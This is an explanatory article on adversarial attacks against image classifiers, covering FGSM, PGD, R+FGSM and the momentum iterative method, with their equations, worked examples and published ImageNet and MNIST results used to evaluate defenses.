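# The momentum iterative method and R+FGSM: how they differ from PGD and what they reveal about a defense

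## What does an adversarial attack measure when it is used to test a defense?

The momentum iterative method (MIM) and R+FGSM are attacks, which are algorithms that make image classifiers err. Each starts from a picture that a classifier labels correctly and computes a change, usually too small for a person to notice, that leads the classifier to a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Both attacks date from 2017 and are closely related to projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual starting point for testing a defense. Researchers who propose a defense attack their own model and report the share of pictures it still labels correctly. That share depends on both the defense and how well the attack searched for adversarial examples, and readers often can't easily tell how much each contributed.

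An image is stored as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A neural network turns that list, x, into a probability for every possible label. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to make a quantity called the loss small. For classification, the loss L(x, y) is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

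An attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large. It mainly uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss grows as that value grows. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all the entries in one pass.

In the best-known case, the network GoogLeNet labels a photograph a panda and an altered copy, with high confidence, a gibbon. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made the copy for *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by moving the pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), reprints the example.

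### The budget and the inner problem

Without some limit on the change the exercise is empty, since an attacker could simply swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore want every defense to come with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker is after, what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change. In the threat model that matters for MIM, R+FGSM and PGD, any wrong label counts as a success, and the attacker may move each coordinate of the image by at most a fixed amount ε, the budget:

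$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The L∞ norm on the left is the size of the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker may change every pixel, as long as no value changes by more than ε. The permitted images fill a box around x with sides of length 2ε. Papers give ε either on the 0–255 scale of stored pixel values or on a 0–1 scale, so 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second. Common choices are 0.3 on the 0–1 scale for MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

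The box represents a real attacker only crudely. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited, but they use it because it is precise enough to allow measurement and because a model that fails inside a small box will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

Within the box, the attacker wants the image with the highest loss:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x', y)$$

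*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls this the inner maximisation problem, because it treats training as an outer problem of choosing the parameters that minimise the average of these worst-case losses. An attack works on the inner problem. For networks of realistic size, finding an exact solution is usually infeasible, because the loss has many local peaks inside the box and the box is enormous. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so its box has 2³⁰⁷² corners. MIM, R+FGSM and PGD are all heuristic searches for a high point.

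### Why a failed attack proves little

Papers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after the attack. It is an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy on those images. Suppose the attack runs on 1,000 images and the model labels 700 of them correctly afterwards. Each of the other 300 has a known version within the budget that the model gets wrong, and anyone can check it. The attack found no such version of the 700, but one may exist where it did not search. The true worst-case accuracy on these 1,000 images is therefore at most 70%, and the experiment does not rule out zero.

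Further attacks can lower the bound but never raise it. If another attack breaks 250 images, 100 of which are among the 300 already broken, the two attacks together have broken 450 and the bound drops to 55%. The new attack alone would have given a bound of 75%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) applies this principle in AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds and counts an image as broken if any of the four breaks it.

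Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define the true adversarial risk as the average, over the data, of the highest loss in each box. A test reports the average loss at the points that one particular attack found. Since those points lie inside the boxes, the reported figure cannot exceed the true one, and any shortcoming of the search lowers it. Ordinary test accuracy can err in either direction, and a larger test set brings it closer to the true value. Here, ten times as many images would only measure more precisely how the model does against that one attack. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between true and measured risk the model's obscurity to the attack.

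A defense's measured accuracy can be much lower under a stronger attack. Uesato and colleagues re-tested published defenses, unchanged, with stronger attacks. These included SPSA, which does not need the network's gradients because it estimates slopes from the loss at pairs of nearby images. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a defense for CIFAR-10, fell from 75% to below 10% at ε = 8. That of the High-level Guided Denoiser, a defense for the large photograph collection ImageNet, fell from 75% to 0% at ε = 2. By contrast, a CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples originally scored 47%, and the re-test showed only that its accuracy was below that.

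Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that an attack was too weak to test a defense. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on the 0–1 scale, after testing with only a single-step attack. With a budget of just over 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey rectangle, and no classifier can then do better than guess, so the 70% reflects the weakness of the single-step attack.

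Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defense, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks very often fail because somebody made a correctable mistake in applying them. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no image in the box changes the label. Such proofs exist, but mostly for networks designed with the proof in mind, and they cover only the test images on which they were carried out.

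### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, solves the inner problem under a simplifying assumption: inside the box, the loss is a straight slope. Write δ for the change and g for the gradient at x. Then

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

and each coordinate contributes to the sum independently of the others. Where g is positive, the best choice is the largest permitted increase, +ε. Where g is negative, it is −ε. The steepness of the slope in a coordinate has no bearing on the choice, only its sign does. The result is

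$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

A change this small does so much damage because thousands of tiny contributions add up. If a linear score has 3,072 weights, each 0.01 in size, and ε is 0.03, a change that follows the signs of the weights shifts the score by 0.03 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.92. A change of the same size with random signs mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by about 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial examples exist mainly because neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

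For logistic regression, a linear model, the sign step is exactly the change within the box that increases the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise such a model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on the task of telling 3s from 7s in MNIST. For a deep network, the sign step only approximates the worst change, and its accuracy depends on how close to linear the loss is between x and the corner of the box where the step lands.

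The obvious remedy for a curved loss is to take shorter steps and look again after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with what they called the basic iterative method, which many later papers call I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which for an L∞ box clips each coordinate separately to the nearest permitted value. Clipping also keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on that scale and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. For ε = 8 that makes 10 steps, slightly more than the 8 a pixel needs to reach the edge of the box. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced MIM, mentions the simpler option of taking T steps of size ε/T,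 so that no coordinate can exceed the budget.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the iterative one produced better adversarial images for perturbation budgets below 48 on the 0–255 scale. They also warned that no method in their paper is guaranteed to make the model misclassify an image, and that the attacks sometimes fail.

PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues used, keeps the I-FGSM update and changes the starting point, which is now a random point in the box:

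$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$$

Carlini and colleagues consider I-FGSM and PGD nearly identical apart from PGD's initial random step, and see little use in running both. Implementations also differ in smaller ways, such as how they use the gradient. Uesato and colleagues pass it to Adam, a standard optimiser, while Mądry and colleagues use only its sign because that makes the step size easier to choose.

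An image with only three coordinates is enough to illustrate one PGD iteration. Let the original be (100, 150, 200) on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2, the values Mądry and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 model. The permitted ranges are then 92 to 108, 142 to 158 and 192 to 208. Suppose the search is at (107, 145, 200).

1. Gradient: one backpropagation pass at the current point gives, say, (0.03, −0.40, 0.001).
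2. Sign: this becomes (+1, −1, +1). The third coordinate, where the loss hardly changes, now counts for as much as the second.
3. Step: adding 2 times the signs gives (109, 143, 202).
4. Projection: 109 lies outside its range and goes back to 108, so the new point is (108, 143, 202).

PGD computes a new gradient after each step. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps in training, which let a coordinate move up to 14 units in a box 16 units wide, so later steps can correct an early mistake. FGSM can't make such corrections because it computes the gradient only once.

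### Random starts, restarts and a conjecture

If the gradient at x is a poor guide to the rest of the box, a search that always starts from x will go wrong in the same way every time. A different starting point gives a different gradient and often leads to a different local peak. A restart repeats the run from a new random point, and the tester counts the image as broken if any run breaks it. Based on earlier work, Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten starting points.

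Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model on PGD examples, and their published results for it show how much the extra searching can matter. The model and the budget (ε = 0.3) are the same in every row.

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one run | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
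| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The model misclassifies 4.4% of the images under FGSM and 10.7% under the longest PGD search, more than twice as many. Its accuracy is still falling in the last row, so even 89.3% is only an upper bound on its accuracy under attack. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy is 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Mądry and colleagues took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random points in its box, continuing every run until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, both for ordinarily trained networks and for networks trained on PGD examples, though they were much lower for the latter. Pairs of end points were about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the loss dipped along the line between them, which suggests that the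 loss has many separate local maxima of nearly equal value.

This led to the idea of PGD as a universal first-order adversary. A first-order attack uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no such attack will find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD also withstands all other first-order attacks.

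The evidence for the conjecture comes mostly from PGD itself. A hundred thousand runs that reach about the same loss show that the method is consistent, but not that no higher loss exists. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much larger values may exist, though their experiments suggest that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. The strength of the evidence also depends on the network. Athalye and colleagues believe that PGD training leaves a network's gradients usable, and for such a network tight clustering is decent evidence that the search is near the highest loss. On a network with useless gradients, the final losses could cluster just as tightly because every run got stuck.

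The conjecture covers both MIM and R+FGSM, since they use only gradients of the loss. If it held for every network, neither could do noticeably better than a thorough PGD search on a model whose gradients the attacker can compute. The reasons to run them would then be that they need less computation, or that their examples work well against other models.

### White-box attacks, transfer attacks and gradient masking

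An attacker who can compute the target's own gradients is carrying out a white-box attack, which assumes full access to the network's architecture and parameters and to the defense around it. Carlini and colleagues justify giving the attacker this much access with Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of security engineering that a system should stay safe even when its opponents know how it works, apart from a small, replaceable secret such as a key.

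A transfer attack does not use the target's gradients. The attacker computes adversarial examples on another network, the surrogate, and submits them to the target. These examples often fool the target too, even when the two networks have different architectures and training data. Because the attacker has less information about the target, a transfer attack should do less damage than a white-box attack. This holds for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, where the strongest PGD search leaves accuracy at 95.7% when computed on an independently trained copy of the network and at 89.3% when computed on the model itself.

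A transfer attack can make a defense look stronger than it is, however much computation the attack uses. Even a perfect search on the surrogate finds the surrogate's worst inputs, which may not be the target's. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended model whose accuracy barely changed under a transfer attack, although its true accuracy under attack was zero.

White-box attacks can also fail because of gradient masking, which means that a model's gradients are useless or misleading for finding adversarial examples, even though those examples still exist. A defender may cause this deliberately, for instance by adding a processing step that has no derivative, or accidentally during training. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) applies the term to a whole category of defenses and evades them with adversarial examples transferred from a substitute model.

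R+FGSM and MIM appeared in 2017 in response to these difficulties. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that when a network is trained on single-step examples, such as those from FGSM, its loss curves sharply near the data points. The gradient at the data point, the only one FGSM uses, then poorly predicts how the loss changes across the rest of the box. Their R+FGSM takes a small random step before computing the gradient. It still needs only one gradient computation, and they describe it as a single-step variant of PGD. Dong and colleagues wanted attacks that transferred better to other networks. I-FGSM succeeded almost every time on the source network, which supplied the gradients, but mostly failed on others. FGSM transferred somewhat better but was much weaker on the source network. They designed MIM, which steps along a running sum of past gradients,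 to be strong on both the source network and others.

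## How does R+FGSM work, and why does a random step make it stronger?

R+FGSM began as a diagnosis of a network that withstood single-step attacks very well and iterative attacks hardly at all. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had produced the network, an Inception v3 classifier for ImageNet, by adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. In each batch of 32 images they replaced 16 with attacked versions, computed afresh from the network's current parameters. To keep the cost down they used Step-LL, an attack that needs only one gradient. FGSM moves an image away from its true label. Step-LL moves it towards y_LL, the label to which the network gives the lowest probability:

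$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y_{LL})\big)$$

Kurakin and colleagues chose this target in their paper on physical-world examples because ImageNet has many similar classes, and an attack that only pushes away from the true label may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. Step-LL also avoids a flaw they call label leaking. A network they trained and tested on FGSM examples scored 87.0% on attacked images at ε = 16 but only 76.6% on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute the change it makes to an image, and they believe the network had learned to infer the label from that change. The effect disappeared with Step-LL.

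At ε = 16, the network trained on Step-LL examples correctly labelled 73.9% of images attacked with a single Step-LL step, close to its 77.6% on clean images. An ordinary Inception v3 labelled 29.5% of the attacked images correctly. But when Kurakin and colleagues repeated the Step-LL update in 20 small steps, the trained network's accuracy fell to 1.5%, barely above the ordinary network's 0.7%. Tramèr and colleagues set out to explain this drop in accuracy.

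### Two ways to make the training loss small

Ideally, adversarial training would lower the highest loss in the box around each image. Training on FGSM examples lowers something else, the loss at the one point where FGSM lands:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\; y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and 𝔼 for the average over the training data. A sufficiently flexible network can make this quantity small in two ways. It can become robust, with a low loss everywhere in the box. Or its loss can curve near each image so that the gradient there leads FGSM to a harmless point, while other points in the box still have a high loss. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

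The objective contains only the loss at the attack's end point, so it doesn't favour the robust solution. The parameters determine both the network's labels and the gradient used to compute the attack, so training can reduce the loss by weakening the attack. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer didn't intend.

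The adversarially trained network did more than overfit to Step-LL examples. If it had only learned to recognise Step-LL changes, the changes computed from its gradients should still work on other networks. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on an Inception v4 trained without adversarial examples. Its error rate was 39.2% on examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3 and 31.1% on examples computed on the adversarially trained one, so the changes had become weaker in general.

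### What happens to the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues examined Kurakin and colleagues' network and an Inception ResNet v2, another ImageNet classifier, which they trained in the same way. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss reached by Step-LL with that reached by an iterative attack in the same box. On average, the single step achieved 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on Kurakin and colleagues' version. For the Inception ResNet v2, the share was 17% without this training and 8% with it. The iterative attack may also miss the highest loss in the box, so the single step's share of the true maximum could be lower than these figures but not higher.

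They also measured the cosine of the angle between the single-step change and the iterative one. A cosine of 1 means the two changes point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular. The average was 0.13 for the ordinary Inception v3, which is far more agreement than two unrelated directions would have in a space with hundreds of thousands of coordinates. For the adversarially trained network, it was 0.02.

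The average gradient norm was 0.10 for the ordinary network and 0.17 for the trained one, so the loss surface near the images had become steeper. A nearly flat surface, where the gradient is close to zero and carries little information, therefore cannot explain these results. Plots of the loss around individual images also showed the sharp curvature.

This made the gradient almost useless to an attacker for most images. Tramèr and colleagues took 500 correctly classified images and searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular changes per image that lay close to the gradient's direction and fooled the network. On the trained Inception v3, with budgets of 10 and 16, they found none for about 80% of the images and 90 or more for most of the rest.

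An attacker could do better by transferring examples from another model than by using the defended network's own gradient. Step-LL examples computed on the defended network led to an error rate of 26.6%, not much above the 22.0% on clean images, while examples transferred from the undefended Inception v4 raised it to 36.3%. On an ordinary Inception v3, the attack computed on the network itself was stronger, as is normal, with an error rate of 69.6% compared with 43.8% for the best transfer.

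Other networks show the same damage, and it develops during training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that when a large network was trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, FGSM reached about the same loss as PGD early in training. Later, when sharp curvature had appeared near the images, the two losses were very different.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured the change more directly. They defined gradient alignment as the average cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random point in its box. If the loss is linear inside the box, the alignment is 1. When they trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on FGSM examples at ε = 8, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, and accuracy under FGSM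 rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the cause in a very small network with one layer of four filters, small patterns that it slides across the image. During FGSM training, one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. On a clean image its output was mostly negative, and the network's activation function sets negative values to zero, so the filter contributed almost nothing to the gradient. Adding a little random noise to the image made nearly half of those outputs positive, so the filter began to affect the gradient. When they set the filter to zero, the alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters of this kind in deep networks, so the mechanism may be different there, but the small network shows that the gradient a short random distance from the image can include something that the gradient at the image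 leaves out.

### The attack

If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can compute the gradient somewhere else. R+FGSM does this with a random step of size α, where α is smaller than ε, and spends the rest of the budget on an ordinary sign step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)\big)$$

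A draw from 𝒩(0, I) gives one independent Gaussian random number for each coordinate. The attack uses only the signs of these numbers, so each coordinate moves up or down by exactly α with equal probability. This makes x' a random corner of a smaller box with half-width α, whereas PGD starts anywhere in the full box.

The result always stays within the budget, because no coordinate can move by more than α + (ε − α) = ε. R+FGSM therefore needs no projection onto the box, only the usual clipping to valid pixel values. For the same image (100, 150, 200), with ε = 8 and α = 4, random signs of (+1, −1, −1) give (104, 146, 196) after the first step. If the gradient there has the signs (+1, −1, +1), the second step gives (108, 142, 200). The first two coordinates have moved by the full 8, while the two steps cancelled out in the third.

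Some software uses the name R+FGSM for a different attack. The version in *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks for PyTorch, adds a projection and a setting for the number of gradient steps. Its usage example sets that number to 2, so the attack computes two gradients, and its results aren't directly comparable with those of Tramèr and colleagues.

### What the random step costs

On a loss that really is linear, the random step is a waste of budget. Write g for the gradient, which is then the same everywhere in the box, and s for the list of random signs. FGSM raises the loss by

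$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

and R+FGSM raises it by

$$\alpha \sum_i g_i s_i + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\|g\|_1$$

Each random sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the first sum is zero on average and the expected gain is (ε − α)‖g‖₁. Tramèr and colleagues used α = ε/2 in their ImageNet experiments, which makes the expected gain half of FGSM's.

The same loss is visible in the individual coordinates. If the random signs are independent of the gradient's signs, they agree in about half the coordinates, which change by +ε or −ε, exactly as they would under FGSM. In the other half, the two steps oppose each other, and the net change in the gradient's direction is ε − 2α. For α = ε/2 this is zero, so about half of the coordinates don't change.

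The random step won't make up the difference by chance either. In the earlier example of a linear score with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.03, FGSM shifts the score by about 0.92. R+FGSM with α = 0.015 shifts it by 0.46 on average, and the random step typically adds or removes less than 0.01.

R+FGSM should therefore be weaker than FGSM wherever the loss is close to linear. If it is stronger, either the gradient must have changed between x and x' or FGSM's full-length step must have overshot, and both require curvature. Running R+FGSM can therefore test, with little compute, whether the single-step result is trustworthy.

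### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues compared three attacks on 10,000 ImageNet test images, with ε = 16 and α = 8. All three aim for the least likely label. R+Step-LL is R+FGSM with that target. Iter-LL takes two steps of size 8 and computes a new gradient for each. The table gives the error rate, the share of images that the network gets wrong.

| Network | Step-LL (1 gradient) | R+Step-LL (1 gradient) | Iter-LL (2 gradients) |
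|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on Step-LL | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on Step-LL | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Taking a random step before computing the gradient raised the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 by 38 percentage points, even though the attack computed no extra gradient and used half its perturbation budget on the random step. Much of the model's apparent robustness therefore depended on where Step-LL computed its gradient. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the random step raised the error by 16 points.

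Iter-LL and R+Step-LL differ only in their first step. Iter-LL follows the gradient at the image to reach its intermediate point, while R+Step-LL takes a random step. Both then take a step of size 8 along the gradient at that point. Iter-LL was stronger by 6 to 14 points on the three undefended networks, but R+Step-LL was stronger by 6.5 points on the adversarially trained Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

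That conclusion doesn't extend to the trained Inception ResNet v2, where Iter-LL still beat the random step, 41.6% to 37.5%. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about half a point, so both differences are real for these two networks. But the table includes only one trained network of each kind, so it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same order. The advantage of a random step over a gradient step also disappeared in networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained partly on examples from other models, a method they call ensemble adversarial training.

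A made-up loss for a single pixel reproduces the order found on the trained Inception v3. The pixel can move by up to 8 in either direction. The loss rises by 0.01 for each unit the pixel brightens, except within one unit of the original value, where it falls by 0.02 per unit. The loss is highest at +8, at 0.05 above its starting value.

- FGSM sees the falling slope at the original value, moves to −8 and lowers the loss by 0.05.
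- The two-step attack moves to −4, finds the rising slope there and goes back to 0. The loss hasn't changed.
- R+FGSM jumps to +4 or −4. The slope rises at both points, so the attack ends at +8 or at 0, and the loss goes up by 0.025 on average.

The two-step attack uses its second gradient to undo the damage done by the first, while the random step does no such damage. Without the small dip around the original value, FGSM and the two-step attack would both gain 0.08, and R+FGSM would gain 0.04.

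R+Step-LL is still much weaker than a thorough search. It leaves the trained Inception v3 with 35.2% accuracy, while Kurakin and colleagues' 20-step attack had already reduced it to 1.5%. A tester who used only R+Step-LL would have seen that the single-step figure was too high, but would still have overestimated the network's robustness by more than 30 percentage points.

### Is it the new location or the shorter step?

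R+FGSM differs from FGSM by computing the gradient at another point and following it for a shorter distance, ε − α instead of ε. The shorter distance could help by itself. A linear approximation gets worse farther from the point where it was made, and for a smoothly curved loss the error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so half the step has about a quarter of the error. Andriushchenko and Flammarion similarly argue that random steps help FGSM training mainly because they make the changes smaller on average, and that the randomness itself matters little.

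On some networks, a shorter step is the stronger attack. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at ε = 8. After the network's accuracy under PGD had collapsed, FGSM lowered accuracy most at about 20% of its full step length, and accuracy rose again with longer steps. They found that a new decision boundary had formed along the FGSM direction, so a short step crosses into a wrong class and the full step crosses back. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also describes models that seem robust to perturbations of the maximum size but fail at smaller ones. If R+FGSM beats FGSM on such a network, its shorter step may account for part of the gain.

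Kurakin and colleagues had earlier tested the trained Inception v3 network with plain Step-LL at several sizes, and the error was 26.5% at ε = 2, 26.0% at 4, 25.5% at 8 and 26.1% at 16. A step of 8 from the original image is no better than a step of 16, yet a step of 8 after a random move of 8 gives an error of 64.8%. The new starting point can explain that increase, but the length of the step can't. The noise might also do some harm of its own, and the table doesn't include an attack with noise alone, which would have helped to check this.

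Step length probably mattered so much less here than for Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli because of how Kurakin and colleagues trained their network. They had noticed that a network trained with one fixed ε becomes robust only to that value, so they drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for every training example. The network was therefore trained on single steps of all lengths from the original image, but never on a step that started somewhere else.

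Step length explains part of the gain on the ordinary Inception v3. Plain Step-LL caused an error of 72.8% at ε = 8 and 70.5% at ε = 16, so halving the step raised the error by 2.3 points. This is also a sign of curvature, because on a linear loss a longer step could never do less harm. The random step raised the error by 10.4 points on the same network, so most of that gain must come from something else.

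### Results on MNIST, and an exception

Tramèr and colleagues took the gains on undefended networks as a sign that the loss is generally less smooth near the data points. Their MNIST results support this more weakly. They tested true FGSM and R+FGSM, at ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, against five small networks. Each network had an ordinary version and a version trained on FGSM examples, which were made with the predicted label instead of the true one to prevent label leaking. The last column gives the highest error from FGSM examples transferred from other ordinary networks.

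| Network | FGSM, ordinary | R+FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, trained | R+FGSM, trained | Best transfer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (convolutional) | 64.7% | 69.7% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B (convolutional, input dropout) | 85.0% | 86.0% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 75.7% | 74.1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C (convolutional) | 81.8% | 81.8% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D (fully connected) | 92.4% | 95.4% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

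On the ordinary versions, the random step made little difference. It strengthened the attack by at most 5 points, changed nothing for C, and weakened the attack by 1.6 points for B without dropout. The claim that undefended networks have a rough loss near the data may hold for ImageNet classifiers but much less for small networks on MNIST.

The random step raised the error by 12 to 36 points on every trained version except B. B is the only one with input dropout, which switches off a random fifth of the input values during training. On the same network without input dropout, R+FGSM raised the error from 4.3% to 40.6%. Tramèr and colleagues believe that dropout makes the attacked images in training more varied, which makes the degenerate solution less likely. Their loss measurements fit this explanation. After training, FGSM reached 8% of the iterative attack's loss on B, but only 1% on B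 without input dropout.

However, dropout helped A, C and D only marginally, and earlier work had found that it considerably lowers accuracy on ImageNet. It also did not leave B's loss close to linear, since FGSM's share had been 25% before training. If a random step does not strengthen the attack, that is therefore only weak evidence that the loss is well-behaved.

On network C, R+FGSM caused errors on 17.1% of the images, while transferred FGSM examples caused errors on 29.3%. The random step had escaped only some of the misleading curvature. Testing with just FGSM and R+FGSM would have missed many adversarial examples that an attacker with less information could find.

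### The random step and transfer

R+FGSM is weaker than FGSM as a transfer attack. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their ImageNet transfer experiment with R+Step-LL, and the error was lower than with plain Step-LL for all 20 pairs of different networks. The error fell from 36.3% to 31.4% when the attack was transferred from Inception v4 to the trained Inception v3, and from 39.2% to 37.2% when it was transferred from the ordinary Inception v3 to Inception v4.

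The linear calculation suggests why. The random step helps by moving away from curvature near the image, but that curvature is specific to the network whose gradient the attack uses. Most of the benefit is therefore lost on a different network, while the attack is still weakened by leaving about half of the coordinates unchanged.

The drop in transfer was largest for the source model on which the random step had helped most. Switching from Step-LL to R+Step-LL raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. But when Tramèr and colleagues tested the examples on an ordinary Inception v3, the switch lowered the error from 36.4% to 26.7%, only 4.7 points above the error on clean images. The random step had mostly exposed weaknesses specific to the adversarially trained network.

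## How does the momentum iterative method work?

MIM changes how an attack uses its gradients, whereas R+FGSM changes the point at which the attack computes its gradient. I-FGSM computes a new gradient at every step and uses its signs for that step only. MIM adds each new gradient to a running sum of the earlier ones and steps along the signs of that sum.

Boris Polyak proposed momentum as an optimisation technique in 1964. It works like a heavy ball rolling down a slope, which keeps much of its speed when the ground changes. The ball rolls through small dips, and pushes in alternating directions cancel out. An attack uses the same arithmetic to climb the loss instead of descending it. Dong, Liao and colleagues applied momentum to I-FGSM in *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum* (2017), hoping for steadier directions and fewer runs that end at a poor local maximum. Dong and colleagues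 published a fuller version, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2018.

### The update

The attack starts from the original image, x₀ = x, with an empty sum, g₀ = 0. It then repeats two updates T times:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}), \qquad \alpha = \varepsilon/T$$

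In words, one iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image x_t.
2. Divide it by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
3. Multiply the old sum by the decay factor μ and add the normalised gradient.
4. Move every coordinate by α, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the new sum.

MIM needs as many gradient computations as I-FGSM with the same number of steps. The only extra requirement is memory for one array the size of the image.

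Writing out the first few sums shows what μ does. If n₀, n₁, n₂ are the normalised gradients at successive points, then g₁ = n₀, g₂ = μn₀ + n₁ and g₃ = μ²n₀ + μn₁ + n₂. In general,

$$g_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \mu^{\,t-1-k}\, n_k$$

With μ = 0, the attack uses only the newest gradient. Dividing that gradient by a positive number doesn't change its signs, so the attack is exactly I-FGSM. With μ = 1, all gradients so far have equal weight. Values between 0 and 1 give older gradients less weight than newer ones. With μ = 0.9, the first gradient's weight falls to 0.39 by the tenth step. Values above 1 give older gradients more weight. With μ = 2, the first gradient has a weight of 512 in the tenth sum, more than the other nine combined (511).

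In network training, μ is normally below 1 because otherwise the sum and the steps can keep growing. MIM can safely use μ = 1 because it takes only the signs of the sum, so every step has the same size however large the sum becomes.

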